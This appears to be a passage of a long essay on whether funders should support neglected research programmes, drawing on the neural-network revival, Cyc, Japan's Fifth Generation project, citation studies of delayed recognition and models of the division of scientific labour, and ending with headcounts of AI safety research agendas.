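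When Communications of the ACM reprinted the paper in 2017, its three authors added that the "essential missing ingredient" had been Li's dataset, ImageNet. By 2012, ImageNet had been open to everyone for about three years, and GPUs were on sale. Unlike most entrants, the Toronto group knew how to train a large network and had a reason to believe it would work.

### A simple model of acceleration

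Suppose that success comes in the later of two years, the feasibility date F and the year R in which the ideas and trained people are ready:

success = max(F, R)

The surviving groups accelerated the success of neural networks by the number of years between 2012 and the date it would have come without them. Large image networks became feasible in about 2009 but did not succeed until 2012, because dropout and the Toronto group's training program were not ready much earlier. If the groups had vanished in the late 1990s, the date of success would have depended on when newcomers started and how long they took. Newcomers might have started as soon as large networks were feasible, or only in 2012, after hand-designed methods had made little progress for a few years.

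| Case | Newcomers start | Year of success | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups survive | – | 2012 | – |
| They vanish, and newcomers rebuild the field in three years | 2009 | 2012 | None |
| | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| They vanish, and newcomers rebuild the field in ten years | 2009 | 2019 | 7 years |
| | 2012 | 2022 | 10 years |

The model treats F as fixed, but companies also build hardware in response to demand. IEEE Spectrum says that Nvidia created CUDA after noticing that researchers were using its graphics chips for other purposes. Neural networks were only one of those purposes, so CUDA would probably have appeared anyway. But fewer neural-network researchers would have meant less demand for later improvements, so the table's figures are slightly too low.

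Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model assumes that newcomers start from nothing on the chosen date, but some would probably have begun earlier, as Ng did. It also leaves out the possibility that survivors misdirected newcomers. Much of the effort between 2006 and 2010 went into pretraining, which turned out to be unnecessary when labelled data were plentiful.

The revival also involved several successes. In speech recognition, large collections of recordings existed well before ImageNet, so neural networks may have become feasible earlier there, and the surviving groups may have sped up progress by a different amount.

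### Three years or ten

Some evidence suggests that newcomers could have revived neural networks quickly. Backpropagation had been discovered several times, so the mathematics would probably not have stopped them, and they could have read the main papers of the 1980s and 1990s in any good library. Several groups also thought of using GPUs within a few years of each other. Malik recalls that after 2012, students, researchers and company employees learned to train deep networks, which he calls "an art", within a year or two.

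That last piece of evidence is less helpful than it looks, because people who learned to train neural networks after 2012 knew that the method worked, could download the Toronto group's program, and could hire or question the group's students. Without the surviving groups, newcomers would have had to decide which of many old methods deserved years of effort. Publication alone had not singled out backpropagation as one that did.

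Even specialists could overlook an obvious experiment. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published an attempt to train a very large plain network on MNIST. They answered that deep networks had seemed no better than shallow ones in early tests, and that proper training on ordinary processors would have taken weeks or months. Someone without experience of neural networks would have been even more likely to give up after a disappointing first run.

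Much of the necessary knowledge was about small practical choices. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the size of the training steps by ten whenever progress stalled, started some neurons with a positive constant so they would be active at first, and shrank the weights slightly at every step. They found that without the shrinking, the network fit even its training images less well. People learn these details mostly from each other. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that LeCun spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto. LeCun later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever were Hinton's students.

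A reasonable guess is that the surviving groups together brought the comeback forward by three to five years. Without them, other researchers would probably not have ignored cheap GPUs, a huge labelled dataset and a contest where progress had stalled for as long as ten years. But these newcomers would probably have been slower than people with 20 years of experience.

A single funder contributed less. If the Toronto group alone had disappeared, the Lugano group would still have had convolutional networks running on GPUs in 2011, with a design that the Toronto group called "somewhat similar" to its own. ImageNet would have been a big step for the Lugano group, since the 2012 contest entry used images with 28 times as many pixels as its traffic-sign images. But it or LeCun's group could plausibly have managed it by 2013 or 2014.

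Google was also getting close by another route, with the cat-recognising network that used 16,000 processor cores. Le and colleagues trained it on 200 by 200 pixel frames from YouTube videos (*Building High-level Features*, 2012). A classifier built on that network achieved the best result up to then on a version of ImageNet with about 20,000 categories. Ng was a co-author, so this work too drew partly on what newcomers had learned from the surviving groups.

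If these guesses are right, CIFAR's programme brought forward the success of large networks by one or two years at most. By 2012 it had cost roughly eight million Canadian dollars. The third premise is therefore probably true, but the record does not support the claim that the programme saved the field, which would require a gain of many more years.

### The bitter lesson

Some people draw nearly the opposite lesson from the comeback. Richard Sutton, whose learning rule TD-Gammon used, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use ever more computing power always outperform others in the end. By his account, building researchers' own knowledge of a problem into a program helps in the short term, then stops helping, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning eventually overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In chess, the program that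 beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to reproduce human understanding of the game.

A funder who accepts this should be wary of paying for many different approaches, because most will be clever ways of building in human knowledge. Sutton calls such work in speech and games a "colossal waste" of researchers' time once enough computing power is available. It would be better to find the few methods that improve with more computation and put most of the money there.

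The years after 2012 fit this advice. Almost every entrant in the next year's ImageNet contest used neural networks. By 2015 better hardware, deeper networks and many technical improvements had cut the error rate to about a third of the 2012 figure, and in 2017 the organisers ended the contest because many entrants had error rates of 5%. IEEE Spectrum cites an OpenAI analysis that found the computation used to train the biggest systems doubled every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards, a change from about 1.4 times a year to more than 11 times. A field that had kept dividing its people and computers equally among rival methods could hardly have grown any one of them so quickly.

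But Sutton's rule is much easier to apply in hindsight. A funder using it in 2000 would have rightly rejected hand-designed image features. The rule would not have helped the funder choose between neural networks and support vector machines, since both learn from data. Kernel methods scaled poorly, which was a reason to prefer neural networks, but this mattered little while most datasets were small. Nor would the rule have shown that plain backpropagation would do better than pretraining, because both can use more computation.

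Sutton's examples are also all successes. He leaves out general methods that had plenty of computing power and still failed, so his essay can't show how often the rule would have misled a funder. The winning network of 2012 did contain some human knowledge. Its convolutional layers assume that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, and that nearby pixels are related. Sutton accepts these assumptions as exceptions, but researchers still had to discover which assumptions to keep.

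His essay supports protecting unpopular research in one respect. He says that far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. If so, ordinary grants encourage researchers to choose methods that look good on today's machines, and a funder who can wait ten years has an advantage.

### Diversity first, concentration later

The two lessons are compatible if they apply at different stages. Before anyone knows which approach works, a funder can keep several going for little money, as CIFAR's budget suggests. Once one approach is clearly the best, more researchers and computers improve it, and companies will pay for much of this because they can sell the results. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all using deep networks within a few years of 2012.

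It is hard to know when an approach has clearly won. The 2012 result was unusually good evidence because the sceptics had chosen the images, the organisers kept the test labels secret, and the lead was very large. Malik, who was at the workshop where the Toronto group presented it, recalls that people were impressed but still asked whether the result was fragile and whether the method would extend to finding objects within a picture. Sceptics and believers both investigated, and had convincing answers in a year or two.

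The 2006 result, a lead of 15 digits on a toy dataset, could not have justified putting all neural-network funding into pretraining. Doing so might have left the Lugano group without money for its work on plain backpropagation. The surviving groups were useful partly because they disagreed about what to try.

Computer vision had also concentrated on hand-designed features too early. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others because a neural-network system gave no insight into how to design a vision system. That objection would have applied no matter how well the network performed. A field can safely narrow to one approach only if it has first agreed on a test that an unpopular approach could pass.

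## Neglected programmes that never revived

The fourth premise of the funding argument is that a success like neural networks repays the cost of the neglected programmes that fail. The history of neural networks can't show this on its own, since people tell it only because neural networks succeeded. Survivorship bias makes a policy look good when people know its successes but don't count its failures. There could be a famous comeback to write about whether one neglected programme in three eventually succeeded or only one in three hundred, so a single comeback can't establish the success rate.

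Failed research programmes are easy to forget, even when they were once prominent. In 1996, according to Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Andy Clark named the three main approaches to AI as symbolic AI, connectionism and artificial life, in which he included insect-like robots and programs that evolve by variation and selection. Artificial life faded as a unified science, and hardly anyone draws lessons about funding from it.

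The argument is for funding research that most experts have given up on, so the only failures that count against its premise are programmes that someone kept funding after most experts had left. A programme that failed while it was popular shows only that popular research fails too, which is, if anything, a reason to trust the majority less.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems were programs like MYCIN that applied a specialist's rules to new cases. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rules that caused it. The best-known commercial example, described in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, was XCON, which started with 480 rules and worked out how to configure computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40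 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, and the market collapsed. Programmers kept using the same basic idea in the 1990s under the name "business logic".

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a more ambitious attempt to build computers for symbolic AI. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist at Keio University. The aim was to build a machine with about 1,000 processors that could make 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. The project took eleven years instead of the planned ten and cost about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million and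 puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The researchers chose Prolog, a programming language in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a chain of rules that proves a conclusion. If one rule leads nowhere, the computer backtracks and tries another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that the project switched to a different language because backtracking was very hard to combine with many processors working at once. In the new language, the computer commits to the first rule whose conditions hold. This change suited parallel machines but gave up the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI.

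Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project's gains from parallel processing and its use of logic to design both machines and software. Critics complained that it produced nothing commercial. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, answered that its purpose had been basic research for the international community. That is a fair defence, but much of the software ran only on the project's own machines, and the ministry had to pay for two more years of work to move it to ordinary computers.

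Neither case tests the premise, because both programmes were very fashionable when they were funded. In the late 1980s the phrase "expert system" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence". The Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments so much that Britain, Europe and the United States started large programmes in response. Furukawa says that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before, so the choice of language was bold. But a national committee made that choice after more than a hundred meetings, and Prolog was too new for the field to have abandoned it.

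### Cyc after the fashion changed

Cyc is a much better test. Doug Lenat, a computer science professor at Stanford, wanted to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand, such as that parents are older than their children. He expected Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1984 he joined the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium American companies had set up in response to the Fifth Generation project. His plan was in fashion then, since most AI researchers thought intelligence depended mainly on having enough knowledge. For ten years, Cyc's managers had to report to MCC only once or twice a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005).

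By 1994 the boom was over, and the project became a separate company, Cycorp. About half its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for work that let users search several databases with one query. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps 50% of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. He thought that building a Cyc large enough to support countless programs could easily take another two decades. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers had declared it ready.

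Published figures for Cyc's funding and staffing vary widely. Communications of the ACM reports that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Over ten years, 400 researchers would amount to 4,000 person-years, but Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported only 100 person-years of work and about a million hand-written statements of common sense. The 400 researchers and $500 million probably describe the whole MCC consortium. Liu, in *Cyc*, gives a total of $200 million, 2,000 person-years and 30 million rules over 40 years, and finds no evidence that the system ever reached general intelligence.

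If Lenat and Liu are both right, about 95% of the work on Cyc took place after hand-written knowledge had gone out of fashion. The programme therefore had three decades of steady money and a leader who never lost interest, which is what supporters of the funding argument want for neglected research. Much like neural networks in the 1970s, it survived on funding from people who wanted something else from it.

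Lenat's forecasts were also wrong. In 1986 he expected Cyc to need 350 person-years of work even to approach success, according to an obituary on Dignity Memorial. Communications of the ACM gives his estimate as about 2,000 person-years. His team put in even the larger amount, but Cyc still did not learn the rest of its knowledge by itself.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, writes that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done". This defends Lenat's goal but gives little support to his method, since large language models have learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from text that nobody wrote to teach them.

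### Neglected winners

A fair assessment of neglected research must count successes as well as failures, and statistical speech recognition was one of the successes. In the 1970s, when most researchers working on language programs believed that a computer needed knowledge of grammar and the world, a group at IBM led by Fred Jelinek tried to recognise speech with statistics instead. They trained a model on a huge collection of text, including 100 million words of legal documents, to predict which word was likely to come next. By 1984 the system could transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By about 1992 similar statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most research on language programs.

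IBM's method of speech recognition was a minority approach that won in less than 20 years. But it didn't lose support after being popular, as neural networks did, so it wasn't neglected in the same sense. IBM paid for the work because speech recognition might create a market for its mainframes.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the classic example from another science. He published his pea experiments in 1866, and almost nobody noticed their importance until 1900, when botanists who had been crossing plants themselves came across his paper. Mendel was right, but nobody had to support a school of Mendelian research for those 34 years, because his paper was in libraries and other people repeated the work once they were interested in the question.

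Cold fusion, unlike neural networks, has not revived so far. In 1989 two chemists announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists gave up on the claim within months. A small group of researchers has kept working on it since, but has not produced an effect that other laboratories can reliably reproduce.

Any list of programmes that never revived is provisional. A list drawn up in 1980 would have included neural networks, so Cyc and cold fusion could still revive. But a funder can't wait indefinitely to find out, and a handful of remembered cases is far too few to estimate how often neglected programmes succeed.

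### How often neglected papers revive

Citation studies cover millions of cases, but each case is a single paper rather than a research programme. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that other researchers ignore for years and then suddenly cite a lot. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), Glänzel and Garfield examined 450,000 papers from 1980, looking for those with few citations in their first five years and at least 50, or ten times a benchmark for the journal, in the next fifteen. They found 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000.

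This count depends on where one draws the lines. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed thresholds by giving every paper a "beauty coefficient":

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed over years t = 0 to tₘ

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, and tₘ is the year with the most. ℓₜ is the number the paper would have received in year t if its citations had risen in a straight line from the first year to the peak. A paper that gets no citations for 20 years and then 100 in year 20 has a B of 950. If it had collected five citations a year from year 1 to year 19, B would be 171. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line to the peak has a B of zero.

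Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers and found no gap in B separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, so they say the phenomenon is not exceptional. Extreme cases are still rare. A paper needs a B of about 33 to be in the top 1%, and only 1,000 papers reach 318. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because many papers get some of their recognition late but very few go from almost complete neglect to fame.

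For a funder, the more useful number is the share of long-neglected papers that revive. Lachance and Larivière come closest to measuring this in *On the Citation Lifecycle of Papers with Delayed Recognition*. They collected 127,284 papers from 1963 to 1975 that had no citations for at least ten years and then got one. More than half never got a second. Only 82, about one in 1,550, ended up with more than 50 citations, compared with 11% of papers that were noticed sooner. Even this rate overstates the chance of revival, because it leaves out papers that were never cited. Ke and colleagues also left out never-cited papers, and their database contained 12.8 million of them.

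One error goes in the opposite direction, because some papers wake up only after a study's observation period has ended. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition had only 10 citations by 2004, when another researcher made the subject popular, and 187 afterwards. But long sleepers make little difference overall. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) reports that the chance of waking from a deep sleep falls steeply the longer the sleep has lasted.

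None of these rates is an estimate for research programmes. A programme consists of many papers and needs only one important success, while 50 citations may be worth very little. Keeping a paper also costs almost nothing, whereas a programme needs salaries and students. In 1958 the chemists Hummers and Offeman published a way to make graphitic oxide, and by Ke and colleagues' measure, citations to their paper began to surge in 2007. The paper needed no funding in the meantime. Neural networks were different because much of the skill of training them was never published.

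How papers are rediscovered may be more relevant to programmes than how often it happens. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Some early discoverers of backpropagation also worked in other disciplines. A funder that wants to revive neglected ideas might therefore get more for its money by paying outsiders to search the old literature than by supporting the original groups for decades.

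Papers by famous scientists can be neglected too. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics is among the most extreme cases, and its citations didn't take off until 1994. Ke and colleagues suggest that a topic can be premature no matter who introduces it.

### The break-even sum

The success rate of neglected programmes is unknown, but a funder can still ask how high it would have to be to justify the cost. For illustration, if a funder supported 20 neglected programmes at $2 million a year each for 20 years, each would cost $40 million and the portfolio would cost $800 million. If only one succeeded, it would have to be worth at least $800 million to cover the cost of all 20.

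Only the years by which the funder brought a success forward count towards its value. With C the cost of one programme, p the chance that it succeeds, a the acceleration in years and v the value of having the success one year earlier, the policy pays for itself if

p × a × v > C

With C at $40 million, v has to be at least this large:

| Success rate | Cost per success | 1 year gained | 3 years gained | 10 years gained |
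|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | $200 million | $200 million | $67 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 20 | $800 million | $800 million | $267 million | $80 million |
| 1 in 100 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $1.3 billion | $400 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion |

These sums don't account for the delay between paying and benefiting. If the funder could have earned 5% a year elsewhere and the success comes at the end of the 20 years, the portfolio of twenty has to return about $1.3 billion instead of $800 million.

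The table also counts every success equally, although some are worth far more than others. Suppose a funder spends $4 billion on 100 programmes, of which 90 produce nothing, nine produce gains worth $100 million each, and one produces $50 billion. The funder gains almost $47 billion overall, but 98% of the return comes from a single programme. Without it, the other nine successes would bring in $900 million and the funder would lose $3.1 billion.

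A funder with only 20 programmes would probably miss the big success. If each programme has a 1 in 100 chance of being that success, there is an 82% chance that none of them is. Most such funders would therefore lose money, typically about three quarters of what they spent, on a policy that is excellent on average, and anyone who judged them by their records would tell them to stop. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and think a funder wise because it supported neural networks, even if it chose all its programmes at random.

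### Cheap survival and unlimited promises

Defenders of the fourth premise can argue that survival is cheap and that the rare payoffs are huge. CIFAR's programme on neural networks cost about a million Canadian dollars a year, so $2 million is a generous allowance. For what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, a funder could have kept ten neglected programmes going for 20 years. And if having modern neural networks a single year sooner was worth $1 billion, that year alone would have covered the whole illustrative portfolio before discounting. (People who think AI is advancing too fast may count the same year as a loss.)

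Failed programmes also have useful by-products. The Fifth Generation project trained many Japanese researchers in subjects that few people in Japan had studied, and ordinary business software still uses techniques from expert systems. A fair calculation of the programmes' cost would subtract the value of these by-products.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a high failure rate settles the matter. But the $1 billion figure is for a programme that people picked after it had succeeded. A funder in 1970 would have had to pick neural networks out of all the approaches AI researchers had dropped by then.

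The critic's main objection is that the same reasoning would justify funding anything. If a computer with human common sense were worth $1 trillion, and Cyc had one chance in 1,000 of producing it, the expected value would be $1 billion, five times what the project cost in 40 years. A sceptic who put the chance at one in 4,000 would still have to approve it. The calculation would have favoured funding in 1984, 1994 and 2005, because a lack of progress lowers the chance by an amount that nobody can measure and doesn't change the imagined payoff. Supporters of cold fusion can make the same calculation about unlimited cheap energy.

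To meet the objection, a funder has to compare neglected programmes with each other rather than with doing nothing. It can fix the budget first and then choose, say, the best 20 out of 200 applicants. Promising an enormous payoff no longer helps an applicant much, since most of the others can promise one too. The choice then depends on the chances of success, and there is some evidence about those in advance.

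One sign that a neglected programme may be worth funding is a specific obstacle that both critics and supporters recognise and that affordable work might remove. In 1970, critics and supporters of neural networks all knew that nobody could train several layers properly. Cyc's obstacle was always that it did not yet have enough knowledge, and a team can work on that for decades without finding out that the plan is wrong.

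Another kind is measurable improvement on a test that sceptics accept. By 1998 neural networks had shown this too, at least on handwritten digits, where they matched or beat rival methods. Cyc had not, and Liu thinks Cycorp's secrecy and insularity made its claims harder to judge. The Fifth Generation project had precise targets, but they were set in inferences per second, which measure a machine's speed rather than its usefulness. Cold fusion has a clear test, which is whether other laboratories can reproduce it, and they keep failing to do so.

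A funder who demanded both kinds of evidence would have rejected neural networks in 1970, because the perceptrons of the time did badly as soon as problems got harder, and so would have missed them in the decade when they had the least support. A funder who accepted either kind would have supported them, along with many more programmes that were not going to succeed. If this lowered the success rate from one in 20 to one in 100, each success would have to be worth five times as much.

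## Telling herding from justified agreement, in theory and in alignment research

The last premise of the funding argument is that alignment research resembles neural-network research in the respects that matter, including how the majority came to its view. Herding means following others into an approach further than one's own evidence supports. If alignment researchers herd, their low opinion of minority agendas is poor evidence against those agendas, but if they examined the agendas and found them unpromising, a funder has good reason to take their opinion seriously. An outsider can't easily tell the two cases apart, because in both nearly everyone works on the same few things.

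### How sensible choices leave an approach short of people

A field can also neglect an approach when nobody is herding. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by taking X-ray photographs or by building models through guesswork. They all correctly think X-rays are more promising, so they all use X-rays and never find the structure, because only guesswork would have worked.

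Suppose that ten researchers using method A have a 0.60 chance of solving a problem. Nine would have a 0.59 chance, because the tenth adds little. If the tenth person tries method B alone, B has a 0.05 chance of working. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.59) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.61

The field does slightly better with one person on B, but nobody has a reason to be that person. A researcher who wants to be using the method that works stays with A, because 0.60 is higher than 0.05. A researcher who wants credit, and expects to share it equally with everyone using the same method, also stays with A, because a tenth of 0.60 is 0.06, still more than 0.05.

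Nobody in this example copies others or misjudges the evidence. The problem is assuming that knowing which method is better also settles how many people should use it. Kitcher makes this point with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s there were apparently rigorous physical arguments that no force could move the continents. He thinks geology was still better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea.

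### Credit for being first

In the example above, sharing credit is almost enough to make someone switch. With 13 researchers on A and the chance of success still at 0.60, each person's share would be 0.046, which is less than 0.05, so somebody would leave for B. Kitcher concludes that ambitious researchers can divide their work better than selfless ones.

He tries this out with a simple formula for the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it:

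p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is a method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance toward p. In an example with 100 researchers, p is 0.6 for method A and 0.2 for method B, and k is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method will succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. If everyone uses A, the field's chance is 0.60. The best division is 53 people on A and 47 on B, which gives 0.80. Researchers who care only about credit will switch methods until each person's expected share of the credit is about the same on both. That happens when their numbers are in proportion to p, with 75 on A and 25 on B, and the field's chance is then just under 0.80.

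The correction can fail if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher's other formula describes such a method, with s as the number of people who bring it to its full potential:

p(n) = p × (3n² − 2n³/s) / s², for n up to s

Suppose s is 20 and all 100 researchers start on A. Each has an expected share of 0.006. One person who left for B would have a chance of only about 0.0015. Five people who left together would have a chance of 0.031 between them, or 0.00625 each, so they would gain slightly. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory heads who can take their whole group with them.

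Science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if others were close behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains this custom much as Kitcher does, as a way to spread researchers efficiently among programmes. Both explanations require researchers to know roughly how likely each approach is to work. Kitcher concedes that exact probabilities are an idealisation, but thinks scientists often sense that a method is overcrowded. Michael Weisberg, who has criticised both models with Ryan Muldoon, instead assumes that scientists start without this knowledge. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he represents research approaches as points on a landscape whose shape scientists learn only by exploring it.

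Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists could check a proposed structure, but alignment researchers have no agreed test for whether a method will work on systems much more capable than today's. Credit is therefore more likely to go to people with publishable results than to people who have solved the problem, and there is no reason to expect it to spread researchers out as Kitcher describes.

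### Slower sharing of findings

Researchers who learn from each other can give up an approach too soon even if they reason well. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses a computer model to show how. Researchers in the model choose between treatment A, which they know succeeds half the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 50.1% of the time. They know only that B's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the treatment they think is better, sees some colleagues' results, and updates their belief by the rules of probability.

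Because the difference is so small, 1,000 trials of B produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can convince the whole group that B is worse. After that nobody tests B, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the researchers form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, a few are likely to keep believing in B and testing it. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower but more often right.

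Research on peptic ulcers may have gone wrong in this way. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that samples from over 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Few people pursued the bacterial explanation for the next two decades, although it was right. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for establishing it. But medical papers from the decade before Palmer's study suggest that most researchers had already abandoned the idea, so his study may get too much blame, as Minsky and Papert's book did.

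Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with many other settings. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points once B succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, 1,000 trials of B give fewer than 500 successes only about 5% of the time. The ring also helped bigger groups less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference, the fully connected group still reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, taking 20 rounds on average, while the ring reached it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

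Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each has little data, and the rival theories are almost equally good. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpromising theory, which can protect it without anyone having to ignore good data. The need for a period of diversity before consensus was a much more robust result, appearing in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams in general and argues that many aids to group problem-solving work by keeping more solutions under consideration for longer.

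Alignment researchers post most of their results online, so they resemble the fully connected group. A small agenda with little data might meet Zollman's conditions. But the researchers in his model get new evidence in every round about how well a method works, and much of alignment research concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

### Tests for herding

The value of a majority's opinion depends heavily on whether its members judged independently. Suppose two approaches, A and B, seem equally likely to be better, and each researcher picks the better one 60% of the time. Every independent judgment in favour of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten researchers independently choose A, the odds are about 58 to 1. If one chooses A and nine copy that choice, the odds are only 3 to 2. A funder can test for copying by asking researchers privately before they hear each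 other's answers, or by checking whether people with different training and employers reach the same view.

The reasons people give also help distinguish herding from justified agreement. "Nobody has found a way to train two layers" is a reason about the approach itself that an outsider could check, whereas "Nobody serious works on that" is only about other people's choices. Someone who gives only the second kind of reason adds no evidence, however many people repeat it.

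Finally, a funder can ask what evidence there is about the rejected approach itself. Good results from method A are a reason to work on A, but they don't show that B would fail. Showing that requires someone to have seriously tried B or proved something about it. This test is the hardest to apply because an approach without researchers produces few results, good or bad. Weak evidence against it therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people left too soon.

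The tests give a mixed result for neural networks around 1970. Widrow's and Rosen's groups separately got stuck on the same problem, but ARPA's choice of symbolic AI is much weaker evidence that the agreement was justified, and the best-known proofs didn't apply to networks with several trainable layers. A mixed result should make a funder less confident in the majority, but it can't show that the minority is right.

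### How many people work on what

Organisations working on technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 620 full-time researchers in September 2025, roughly twice the estimate for 2022. This figure comes from a list of 70 organisations, whose compiler estimated staff numbers from their websites. The number of researchers had grown by about 21% a year, and at that rate would reach about 750 by the autumn of 2026. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment, since it also includes protecting models against misuse. Another 500 or so people worked on policy and other non-technical questions.

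The list gives each organisation a single label. Adding up the active organisations under each label gives these rough totals:

| Area | Typical work | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed and other work | Broad research groups and training programmes | 234 |
| Interpretability | Finding out how a trained network computes its outputs | 122 |
| Evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | 100 |
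| Language-model safety | Studying and correcting the behaviour of current models | 82 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | Making systems that learn from rewards behave as intended | 29 |
| AI security | Defending models against attack | 21 |
| AI control | Getting useful work safely out of models that may be untrustworthy | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | Studying how several AI systems behave together | 11 |
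| Agent foundations | Developing a mathematical theory of agents | 8 |
| Other theory and provable safety | Seeking formal explanations or guarantees | 5 |
| Brain-like AI safety | Studying how to align AI that works like a brain | 1 |

These figures can show only large differences. The list counts all 40 people at the AI company Anthropic as interpretability researchers, and it includes one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also misses many university researchers who don't belong to a safety organisation.

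A bigger uncertainty is whether to count the teams at AI companies that adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, puts this work at more than 500 full-time researchers "in some sense". Counting them could nearly double the size of the field and nearly halve every small agenda's share of it.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links to papers, posts and other sources into agendas. It lists 57 outputs from attempts to provoke bad behaviour in models, 44 from "sparse coding", a way to break a network's activity into parts that people can interpret, and 34 from tests of capabilities. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They say in the review's *Methodology* that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning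 problems that someone can already write a paper about. Their output counts therefore probably understate the amount of early theoretical work.

They also keep a "graveyard" of agendas they know to be inactive, separate from groups that are active but published nothing that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, ended its technical work on agent foundations in 2024 and now appears among the advocacy groups in the list of organisations. The list had shown ten people doing that work, more than in all the remaining agent-foundations groups together.

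### The minority agendas

The table below lists agendas that have few researchers, with the main idea of each, the people or organisations behind it, and its number of outputs in the 2025 review.

| Agenda | Main idea | Who works on it or funds it | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Aligning a superintelligence requires clear concepts of agency, decision and optimisation | Small groups such as Dovetail Research and Orthogonal | 10 |
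| Natural abstractions | A theory of how concepts form could let people translate an AI's concepts into their own | John Wentworth and others | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A single mathematical theory could cover people and AI systems and define alignment between them | CORAL, with about two researchers | 6 |
| Brain-like AI safety | Future AI may learn as brains do, so researchers should study how brains produce social and moral instincts | Steven Byrnes, employed by the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation | 6 |
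| Guaranteed-safe AI | An AI's outputs should come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal specification | ARIA, a British public research funder | 5 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a network could predict when an unfamiliar input will cause extreme behaviour | Alignment Research Center | 5 |
| Scientist AI | A system that models the world without pursuing goals in it could speed up science more safely | LawZero | 2 |

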